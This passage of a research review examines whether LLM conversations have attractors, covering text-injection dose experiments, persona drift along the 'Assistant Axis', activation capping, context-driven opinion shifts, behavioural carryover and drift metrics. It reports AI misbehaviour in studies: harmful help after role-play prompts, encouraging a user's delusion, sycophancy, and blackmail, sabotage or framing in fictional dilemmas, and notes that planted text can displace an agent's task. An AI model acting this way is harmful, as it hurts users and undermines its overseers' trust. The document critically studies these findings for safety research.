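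An attractor should also bring conversations on different topics closer together. The spread across topics was smaller at the last turn than at the first for three models and larger for the other five. Six models have exactly the same spread at the first turn, probably because the researchers wrote that turn as an opening statement, so the models' own early replies would be a better starting point for the comparison. The debates were still moving away from their original topics at turn 20, so they had not settled.

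The pattern held in two further checks. The models still separated when both copies had a neutral role, and selected debates ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping ran each one three times. Haiku's comments on the conversation also increased gradually, so at least some differences build up over many turns. These results support model-specific tendencies that develop during a conversation, but such tendencies can exist without a basin boundary or a restoring force.

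Ko and Geiping did not test whether settled conversations return to the same state after being disturbed. Their repeated runs started from the same opening, and in the mixed debates the partner continued to influence the model until the last turn. An experimenter could test for a return by replacing the partner with a copy of the model halfway through the debate and checking whether the model goes back to its usual ending.

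## Disturbing a running loop to see whether it returns

A conversation that keeps to one kind of behaviour may be in an attractor, or nothing may have pushed it elsewhere. Disturbing it helps to tell which, because an attractor should bring it back after a small push. For a ball in a trough, we can quickly calculate which pushes are small enough. Tacheny points out that the theorems behind such calculations assume conditions, such as smoothness, that nobody can verify for a language model rewriting text. We therefore have to test by experiment whether the conversation returns.

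An injected passage usually stays in the context, so only the loop's behaviour can return, because its state will never be exactly what it would have been. The experiment needs undisturbed controls to measure the stochastic floor. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a preprint that Pawel Kaplanski posted in April 2026, applies the test with controls and measured doses of text.

### The loop, the injection and the controls

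Kaplanski used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 0.8. A program gave the model a short opening text, built the next prompt from its reply, and repeated this for 30 steps. There were three rules for building the next prompt:

- **Append** adds each reply to the end of the text so far, and the model continues the whole.
- **Replace** keeps only the latest reply, which the model then paraphrases, or summarises and negates.
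- **Dialog** keeps the history but labels the turns as those of a curious user and a helpful agent.

The main experiment used the append rule and 50 opening texts from five families, such as philosophy and practical advice. The program started four runs from each text at every dose, and at step 15 it injected up to 400 tokens. The injected text was a passage that the model had written late in a run from a different opening, so it read like a natural part of such a loop. The preprint calls this text adversarial, although it contained no instructions.

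At each step, Kaplanski computed an embedding of the last 4,000 characters, or about six or seven replies, and an algorithm called k-means sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. Comparing disturbed runs with undisturbed ones from the same opening gives three outcomes:

- **Raw switching:** the disturbed run ends in a different cluster from its undisturbed control.
- **Escape:** the run changes cluster at the injection and ends outside its original cluster.
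- **Persistence:** the run changes cluster at the injection and ends in that same new cluster.

### Results with the append rule

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Points above the stochastic floor | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 7 | 4% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28 | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 | 16% |

The raw switching rate reached 50% at about 40 tokens, or 30 words, and levelled off near 67%. The 40-token estimate is rough because there were only five families of opening text and they responded differently. Three ways of fitting the curve gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242.

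Two undisturbed runs from the same opening ended in different clusters 35% of the time, so most of the switching at 50 tokens would have happened without any injection. The preprint's interval of 31% to 39% for this stochastic floor is too narrow. It was calculated as if 600 comparisons were independent, but four runs from each of 50 openings make only 300 distinct pairs.

A floor from one experiment may not apply to another. In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, the raw switching rate was 54% after model-written text, 24% after an off-topic paragraph and 18% after a string of random words. Irrelevant text is unlikely to make runs more alike than undisturbed runs are, so the pilot's floor was probably below 35%.

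Raw switching compares only endpoints, so it can't show whether a run moved and came back. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the last step, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 were back in the original one and 24 were in a third. Persistence was therefore 16% of all runs and escape was 28%. Kaplanski reports escape of about 36%, which is higher than the 35% of runs that changed cluster at the injection.

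Low persistence can look like resistance or recovery. Here it is low partly because 131 runs did not change cluster at the injection. Of the 69 that did, only 19% returned. Some of these may have returned by chance, so the returns are weak evidence of a pull towards the original cluster.

### Clipped and full histories

In the main experiment, the program kept only the last 12,000 characters of text. Kaplanski then repeated it with the full history and added larger doses:

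| Injected tokens | Changed cluster at injection | Escape | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The escape rate passed 50% near 400 tokens. The persistence rate first passed 50% near 1,500 tokens, where its 95% interval was 41% to 61%. Kaplanski concludes that a loop's memory policy, the rule for what it keeps between steps, strongly affects whether a disturbance lasts. On this account, the clipped loop loses the injected text within 10 to 15 steps and then returns to its usual pattern.

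The preprint's settings contradict the explanation that the injected text dropped out of the window. Text at the end of a 12,000-character window drops out only after 12,000 newer characters follow it. At about 600 characters per reply, this takes 20 steps, but the runs ended 14 steps after the injection. The clipping instead removed the opening text and the early replies, which should have made a return harder.

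The two set-ups were also identical up to the injection. The text was about 10,000 characters long at step 15, and 400 tokens add about 1,600, so the program had not yet clipped anything. Yet 35% of runs changed cluster at that moment in one experiment and 68% in the other. A likely cause is the clustering, if the algorithm drew different boundaries for each experiment. What happened to the displaced runs afterwards was almost the same:

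| After changing cluster at 400 tokens | Clipped history | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in the new cluster | 46% | 43% |
| Ended in the original cluster | 19% | 22% |
| Ended in a third cluster | 35% | 35% |

At the highest dose tested under both policies, clipping had no visible effect on recovery. With the full history, between 16% and 24% of displaced runs returned at doses from 200 to 3,000 tokens. If the original cluster were an attractor, runs should return more often after small doses than after large ones.

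The largest doses are hard to interpret. When the injected passage is about 1,000 tokens or longer, it fills all 4,000 characters that Kaplanski measured, so a change of cluster at the injection reflects the inserted text rather than anything the model wrote.

### Switching that the update rule produces

With the replace rule, between 94% and 100% of runs given the standard injection ended in a different cluster from their controls, even when the injected text was random words. The injected text replaced the model's reply, which is the entire next prompt under this rule, so the program had deleted the old loop and started a new one.

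Kaplanski recognised the problem and added a second procedure, called insertion. The program puts the injected text in the model's context for one reply, then removes the text but keeps the reply. This makes the disturbance closer to a brief push.

| Loop | Injected tokens | Raw switching, standard injection | Raw switching, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
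| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. In the append loop, the rates after insertion are close to the main experiment's 35% floor, so the disturbance either faded or never had much effect. Endpoints alone can't show which. The preprint gives no comparable floor for the replace loops, so some or all of the remaining 12% to 32% could be ordinary sampling variation.

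The replace loops are better evidence that memory policy matters than the clipped histories are. With the same model and type of injected text, the switching rate is 12% or 92% depending on whether the program writes that text into the next prompt. An AI agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary has a similar weakness, since planted text that gets into the summary may displace the original task.

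Software around a model can also create path dependence. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a stored mood variable that changed gradually. Without the variable, hysteresis was zero by construction, and it grew as the variable became slower to change. The model matters too, since different models ended in different places on average when Ko and Geiping kept the debate format fixed.

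The dialog loop seemed fragile at every dose. Raw switching was 62% after 5 tokens of off-topic text, 70% after 20 tokens and 58% after 400 tokens. Switching did not rise consistently with dose, so the conversations may have been diverging anyway, and Kaplanski reports no floor for dialog. Moving the injection from step 15 to step 25 reduced switching from 78% to 52%. Kaplanski interprets this as a basin that hardens with time, but the later injection also leaves only four steps for its effect to grow.

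### An asymmetry that shrank in longer runs

With the full history, persistence was lower at 2,000 tokens than at 1,500 or 3,000, possibly because some destinations hold a run better than others. Kaplanski first checked whether the injected text caused the dip, since at high doses it combined passages from several runs. Repeating a single passage gave almost the same dip, with persistence of 44%, 32% and 40% at the three doses.

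About half of the dip came from the timing of the measurement. Just after a large injection, the last 4,000 characters consist mostly of injected text. Recording the new cluster three steps later, once the model had written some text of its own, reduced the dip from 14 percentage points to 6.5.

Kaplanski also continued the runs to step 79, keeping the original cluster boundaries and timing. The dip shrank from 14 points to 4, mainly because persistence at 2,000 tokens rose from 31% to 46%. The interval for the 4-point dip included zero. A researcher who stopped at step 29 could have mistaken a temporary difference for a lasting one.

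The longer runs also showed no slow recovery. At 1,500 tokens, persistence was 51% at step 29 and 53% at step 79. But the injected passage was still in the context, so these runs don't show whether the new behaviour would last without it.

### What a change of cluster means

Measured persistence depends on which text is used and how it is clustered. With a clipped history and 400 tokens, persistence was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four, and 40% with a method that groups points by density. With only the latest reply and 12 clusters, it was 27%. In a larger collection of append runs, the density method produced only two clusters, so many switches among the 12 clusters may be moves within one large region.

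The embedding model also matters. Kaplanski repeated some measurements with two other embedding models, but not those of persistence or escape. The broad difference between replace loops and the rest remained.

These clusters are also a poor measure of alignment. In the append loops they mostly reflected style, such as sentimental stories, policy discussions and tutorials. A run can move from a story to a tutorial without becoming less safe, or become deceptive while keeping the same style. Kaplanski did not measure refusals, harmful content or accuracy, so 40 tokens is not an estimate of how much text it takes to corrupt an assistant. The same design could test alignment if it used judgements of behaviour instead of the clusters.

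The preprint has a single author, and the only reported replication is the author's own partial rerun on gpt-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model. The rerun confirmed six qualitative patterns, including that model-written text switched more append runs (38%) than random words did (18%). The rerun did not repeat the dose curve, the floor, the persistence measurements or the insertion test. The code and data are public.

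### Comparing the effort to enter and to leave

Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a different test and reports no data. The idea is to compare how hard a model is to push out of a behaviour with how hard it is to push in:

A = R_out / R_in.

R_in is the smallest push that starts the behaviour, and R_out is the smallest push that ends it. Each push is a vector added to the model's activations during generation. A classifier trained on the activations estimates how strongly the behaviour is present, and a push counts as starting or ending the behaviour if this estimate crosses a fixed threshold within a set number of tokens.

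Kelly lists four explanations for why a behaviour lasts, each with its own prediction:

| Explanation | Predicted A | How the behaviour ends as the push grows |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply follows from the context | About 1 | Gradually |
| Training favoured entry into certain behaviours | Above 1 for those behaviours only | Gradually |
| The model's own text reinforces the behaviour | Above 1 | Gradually |
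| The behaviour is a basin | Above 1 for many kinds of behaviour | Hardly at all, then suddenly |

Kelly would start with neutral behaviours such as formality and wordiness. Post-training deliberately encourages refusals and apologies, so an asymmetry in those could come from training alone.

The ratio of the push needed to leave a behaviour to the push needed to enter it can exceed 1 without a basin. Suppose a push shifts the behaviour's log-odds smoothly and equally well in both directions, and the threshold is 50%, where the log-odds are 0. Suppose also that a model entering the behaviour starts at 10% (log-odds of −2.2) and a model leaving it starts at 99% (log-odds of 4.6). Leaving then takes about 2.1 times as large a push as entering (4.6 / 2.2), only because the starting points lie at different distances from the threshold.

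A model that starts at the threshold between two options, with no preference for either, can still be easier to push toward one of them. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) used prompts that favoured opposite options in moral choices. In roughly 40% of the cases where a model had no initial preference, it was significantly easier to move in one direction than in the other.

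Kelly accepts that asymmetry alone is not enough and also looks for a sudden exit. But text that reinforces itself could also produce a sudden exit. If each hostile reply makes another more likely, a moderate push may have little effect until it breaks the pattern. When the state is the text in the context window, this feedback can create a basin or metastable set, so the last two explanations in the table can both be true.

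Kelly considers path dependence the most decisive result. It occurs when two runs reach the same apparent state by different routes and one is harder to move out of it. If their contexts are identical, the model gives both runs the same probabilities, unless the program has kept activations that an earlier push altered. If their contexts differ, the difference in text may fully explain the result.

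Researchers could also calculate Kelly's ratio with injected text instead of altered activations. For a chatbot, they would compare the number of tokens needed to make it hostile with the number needed to make it helpful again. They could not calculate this ratio from Kaplanski's published rates, which combine moves between all pairs of clusters.

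## Persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. It can happen even when nobody inserts text to disturb the model's behaviour. If a model tends to leave that character by itself, the character is at best a metastable set. If each reply mostly follows the user's latest message, the model should return to it as soon as the user changes the subject. But earlier turns might also keep influencing the replies for as long as they stay in the context.

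### Fading instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, studied a narrower kind of drift, away from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a fixed question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely a text is to be French.

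Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's replies. The test question stayed the same while the history grew, so the history must have caused the decline.

Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the mechanism. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were simply spread evenly over a growing context, the share would also have declined within each reply. They showed only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it fall together, and they call the causal link a hypothesis. Boosting attention to the system prompt did make the model follow the instructions for longer,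 with less loss of performance than two other remedies.

### The Assistant Axis

An assistant keeps a recognisable character even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this default character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that did not take on the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.

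They also recorded each model's answers to the same questions in its normal character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = average activation as the normal assistant − average vector of the fully played roles.

A reply's position is the dot product of its average activation with v, and a higher value means a more assistant-like reply. A separate analysis, which did not use the normal assistant, found the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis and ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The normal assistant was almost at one end of it.

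Adding multiples of v to the activations changed the models' behaviour, so the link between the axis and behaviour is causal. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else, such as an economist born in São Paulo. Strong pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, which resembles the spiritual bliss state in self-play. The axis still misses most of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, since all the components of this role space together account for only 19% to 34% of it.

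To observe drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same for all three tested models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one cannot explain the result.

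In a different experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models various roles in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across models. Squaring these figures shows that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The character also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Because the roles came from prompts, the correlation may not hold for a model that drifts gradually during a conversation.

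### Pushed by messages or moving by itself

Lu and colleagues also used an embedding of each user message to predict the position of the model's next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous reply.

Suppose a model starts at 0 on the axis and receives four emotional messages, each with a push of −1. If its position depends only on the latest message, it moves to −1 and stays there. If the pushes add up, it reaches −4 by the fourth message. The measurements look much more like the first case, and Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. On this reading, a model drifts during a therapy-like conversation because the messages become more emotional, and a practical question should bring it back.

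The 10% figure by itself is weaker evidence than it appears. The change between two replies depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. If the model had no memory and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain half as much of the change as of the position, or about 27% to 39%. The figure would fall to 10% if the effects of successive messages were correlated at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. A correlation that high is plausible in a conversation that stays on one subject, but some memory in the model could also lower the figure.

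Another problem is that the analysis pools the 15,000 messages for each model across all four conversation domains. A model could drift a little further with every turn of therapy-like talk, regardless of what the latest message said. The message would still predict the model's position, because its wording indicates that the conversation is therapy-like and often how far it has gone. A better test would predict position from both the latest message and the previous position, within a single domain.

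Messages also depend on earlier turns. A warm reply may encourage the user to confide more, which leads to an even warmer reply. Suppose the model's position always equals the push of the latest message, and the user's next push is −1 plus 0.8 times the model's position. Starting from 0, the model moves to −1, −1.8 and −2.44, and approaches −5. The conversation has an attractor at −5 even though the model has no memory. This attractor depends on both the model and the user, and it disappears if a different user takes over.

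### The same message after different histories

A direct experiment would give a model the same last message after different histories. One history could be 15 turns of therapy-like talk and the other 15 turns of coding help, equal in length and both ending with the same request for a packing list. Sampling many replies from each history would show how much replies vary by chance. If the replies from the two histories were alike in position and behaviour, the latest message would determine the reply. If they differed, the researcher could continue both conversations with identical practical messages and see whether the difference faded.

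A difference in the first reply could just reflect the different text in the context. If the replies kept differing after identical later messages, that would be better evidence of two separate regions.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies is close to the second half of this experiment. A role-play prompt had led Qwen to give unethical help. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, the model's position returned to the assistant range. Lu and colleagues describe this as an Assistant attractor. But practical questions push a model towards the assistant end, so the model could have returned without a restoring force.

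Qwen's behaviour recovered less fully than its position on the axis. It refused the next harmful request in only half of the samples, whereas models without a role prompt gave harmful answers to no more than 4.5% of such questions on average. This is weak evidence that a conversation's history can affect behaviour even when position on the axis looks normal. It comes from a single conversation, though, and that particular request may have been unusually likely to get an answer.

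### Opinions that shift with the context

Stated opinions provide clearer evidence that history matters. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model debated the issue with them or tried to persuade them. In others, the tested models read political books or searched for information. The researchers also tested behaviour by having models choose between actions that implied a view.

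| Model | Opinions changed after debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading and research covered politics, so the columns are not directly comparable. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more stable. Stability also depends on the task, as GPT-5 changed the most of the four models after debate and the least after research.

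These percentages count every changed answer, including any that would have changed if the question had been asked again, so the direction of change is more informative. GPT-5's answers moved 7.2 percentage points in the conservative direction after conservative books and 1.4 points in the progressive direction after progressive books. The final questions were the same and the histories differed, so this is a version of the missing experiment for opinions. The net movements are smaller than the 13.5% of answers that changed because many changes cancelled out.

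Geng and colleagues also found that models' opinions changed early in a persuasive conversation, while their actions kept changing over more rounds. Checking only a model's stated views might therefore miss a later change in what it does.

To find out what caused the shifts, they masked up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political question. Grok 4's shift after conservative books hardly changed. They conclude that the broader framing of the books matters more than specific information about the topic. But at 20 words per sentence, 200 sentences are only 5% of an 80,000-word book, the maximum length, so plenty of relevant argument could remain.

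A model may reasonably change its opinion after reading an argument, and doing so does not mean it has lost its assistant character. Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each task, so their results do not show whether the new opinions persist later in the conversation.

### Does conversation history trap a model?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, argue that a model's past behaviour can trap it. They studied factual errors, refusals and sycophancy (going along with a user regardless of the facts). Three open models answered series of similar questions, and the researchers labelled each answer by whether it showed the behaviour. They then fitted a Markov chain with two states, present and absent.

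Their measure of carryover is the trace of the chain's transition matrix, which adds two probabilities:

trace = P(present after present) + P(absent after absent).

If the previous answer has no influence, these probabilities add up to 1. Their sum averaged 1.31 when successive questions were similar and 1.06 when the questions were in random order. Refusals had the highest values.

Runs of similar questions can produce this pattern even if the model has no memory. Suppose long runs of harmful questions alternate with equally long runs of harmless ones, and a model refuses 90% of the harmful questions and 10% of the harmless ones. After a refusal, the next question is probably harmful too, so another refusal follows 82% of the time. An answer follows an answer equally often, so the trace is 1.64. Shuffling the questions would reduce the trace to 1, even though the model never used its history.

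Simhi and colleagues therefore ran a better test with Llama 3.1 8B, comparing its answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The last column below is the sum of the two probabilities from that test.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
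| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

When the question is held fixed, most of the apparent carryover in refusals disappears, but much of it remains for sycophancy. The comparison is rough because the first two columns average three models. The preceding questions may also have differed in ways other than the model's behaviour. Still, history did affect individual answers. In conversations on similar topics, Llama gave both kinds of answer to between 9% and 33% of the questions that appeared more than once. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain this variation.

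The word "trap" also suggests more persistence than a trace of 1.31 produces. In a two-state chain, the influence of the starting state is multiplied by (trace − 1) at every turn. With a trace of 1.31, only 3% of the initial difference remains after three turns. With 1.59, the highest in the table, 7% remains after five. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two or three turns back had some additional influence, so the real decay may be slower, but the states are still far from absorbing.

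Simhi and colleagues' other evidence for a trap comes from activations. They measured the angle between the average activation when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. The angles ranged from 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and from 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors, and larger angles went with larger traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). But when the questions were shuffled, the angles stayed about the same even though the carryover nearly vanished. A large angle therefore shows that the model represents two behaviours differently, not that it has difficulty moving between them. They acknowledge that their results do not establish causation.

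### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to limit drift during generation. Their method, activation capping, changes a layer's activation h whenever its position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here v has length 1. Suppose v = (1, 0), h = (2, 4) and τ = 5. The position h·v is 2, so the minimum is −3 and the new activation is (2, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). The position rises to 5, and the other component stays the same. If h were (7, 4), the minimum would be 0 and the activation would not change.

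They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of normal and role-play answers. That is close to the normal assistant's average position, so the cap probably also slightly changes many ordinary replies. Capping a single layer was not enough, and the best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to obtain them, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Neither figure measures gradual drift, which Lu and colleagues examined by replaying a few conversations with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusion about awakening an AI, and with capping it responded more cautiously. The simulated user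 could not react to the new replies, so the replays do not show how the conversations would have developed.

Capping is more like a barrier than a basin of attraction, because it has no effect above the threshold and doesn't pull the model towards a typical level from both sides. It also controls only one direction in the activations, and equally distant characters, such as the angel and the demon, can behave very differently. Barrier methods in safe control also take account of where an action will lead.

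### How far character training generalises

Developers can also try to make the assistant character more robust through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic in May. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement. It also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment on measures kept out of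 training.

In one experiment, combining documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave) with stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the study did not measure whether the model's character lasts through a long conversation.

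One finding relevant to persona drift is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on patterns from pretraining, and that moving away from the Claude character weakens the effect of safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the same alignment training can produce different values, depending on the documents a model learned from beforehand.

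Gaps in safety training would explain persona drift more simply than an attractor outside the assistant range. A model's character training may have covered therapy-like and philosophical conversations poorly. If so, adding good examples of them to training should reduce drift in those conversations more than in ones on unrelated subjects. In December, Anthropic's interpretability team listed the basic science of generalisation among its research directions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that safety work increasingly needs interpretability, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

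## Whether drift levels off as a conversation goes on

A model that drifts from its instructions might keep moving further away throughout the conversation or settle at some new level of drift. The usual argument for continued drift is that errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of t correct steps in a row is p^t, the same formula as for one-way switching from Luigi to Waluigi. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation, with assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to show that small gains in p greatly increase how many steps a model can complete. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no error is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%.

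The formula gives the chance that a model has made no errors so far, which can fall towards zero even if the model's behaviour gets no worse. For example, a model that makes independent errors on 1% of steps has the same error rate at step 1,000 as at step 1. Drift keeps growing only if earlier errors persist or make later ones more likely.

### Drift as distance from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They compare a test model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which stands in for a model that keeps to the original goal. Both models receive the same conversation and assign probabilities to the next token. If q(y) is the test model's probability for token y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's, the drift at turn t is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

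D_t = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)).

D_t is zero when the test model and GPT-4.1 assign identical probabilities. If the test model gives two tokens 50% each and GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, D_t is 0.51. Because GPT-4.1 reads the same history as the test model, D_t would miss any drift that affected both models equally.

Their model of how drift changes is

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t.

Here g is the systematic change at the current level, η is random noise no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g is positive below D* and negative above D*, then g acts as a restoring force.

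One of their two experiments was an eight-turn rewriting task. A model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, and so on. Divergence fluctuated around 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B but did not grow steadily. Obeying the user's newer requests counts as drift in this task, although some users would want the model to obey them.

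The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The test models played the customers, each with a goal and a profile, so the results concern simulated users, not assistants. In one example, a customer gave its date of birth against its instructions. Dongre and colleagues repeated the goal at turns 4 and 7, and another model, o1, scored each reply from 1 to 5.

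| Model playing the customer | Divergence | With reminders | Judge's score | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84 | 3.30 (+16%) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86 | 3.38 (+18%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69 | 3.42 (+27%) |

These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect afterwards was probably larger. The judge also saw GPT-4.1's reply, so replies score better on both measures when they resemble GPT-4.1's. Reminders are easy to add and appear to help, but drift sometimes resumed later. An improvement after a reminder doesn't show that the model would have recovered without one.

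### Does the regression show a restoring force?

To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues regress each change in divergence on the current level:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise.

They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force and estimate the equilibrium as −a/b. All six of their slopes are negative.

Rolls of a die would pass the same test. After a six the next roll is usually lower, and after a one it is usually higher, though no roll affects the next. Suppose that D_t is a constant μ plus independent noise e_t with variance σ². The change is then e_(t+1) − e_t, and its covariance with D_t is −σ². Dividing by the variance of D_t gives a slope of −1. The change has variance 2σ², so the share of it that the regression explains is

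R² = (−σ²)² / (σ² × 2σ²) = 0.5.

Independent noise around a constant therefore gives a slope of −1 and an R² of 0.5, with no dynamics at all.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | 1 + b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
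| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

Two of the three baselines match the prediction for pure noise almost exactly. The third is not far off, given that each baseline seems to have only seven data points. Eight turns give seven changes, and all six rank correlations in the paper are values that seven points can produce. With so few points, noise alone makes the slope vary by roughly 0.4.

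Endless drift can pass the test too. If the true level rose by 0.1 every turn and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 1, the slope over seven turns would still be close to −1, because the noise would hide the trend.

With a slope of −2.44, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b = −1.44. The level would jump from one side of the equilibrium to the other, moving further away each time, and after seven turns the distance would be 13 times as large. With so few points, this slope may well be due to chance, but it can't be evidence of a stable equilibrium.

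The paper also gives a bound on the distance from equilibrium, for some λ between 0 and 1:

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ),

where δ̄ is the average strength of the corrections. When corrections are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative, and the bound eventually falls below zero, which is impossible for a distance. For example, with λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 4, the bound after two turns is −1. The error is easy to repair in the linear case. A constant correction lowers the equilibrium itself by δ̄ / (1 − λ), and the noise around the new equilibrium stays as large as before.

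Reminders raised the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper states that they always lowered it. The estimates for GPT-4.1 are also odd, since a model compared with itself on the same history should have zero divergence. All these levels match the rewriting task, not τ-bench, so the regression gives no evidence about τ-bench's customer-service conversations.

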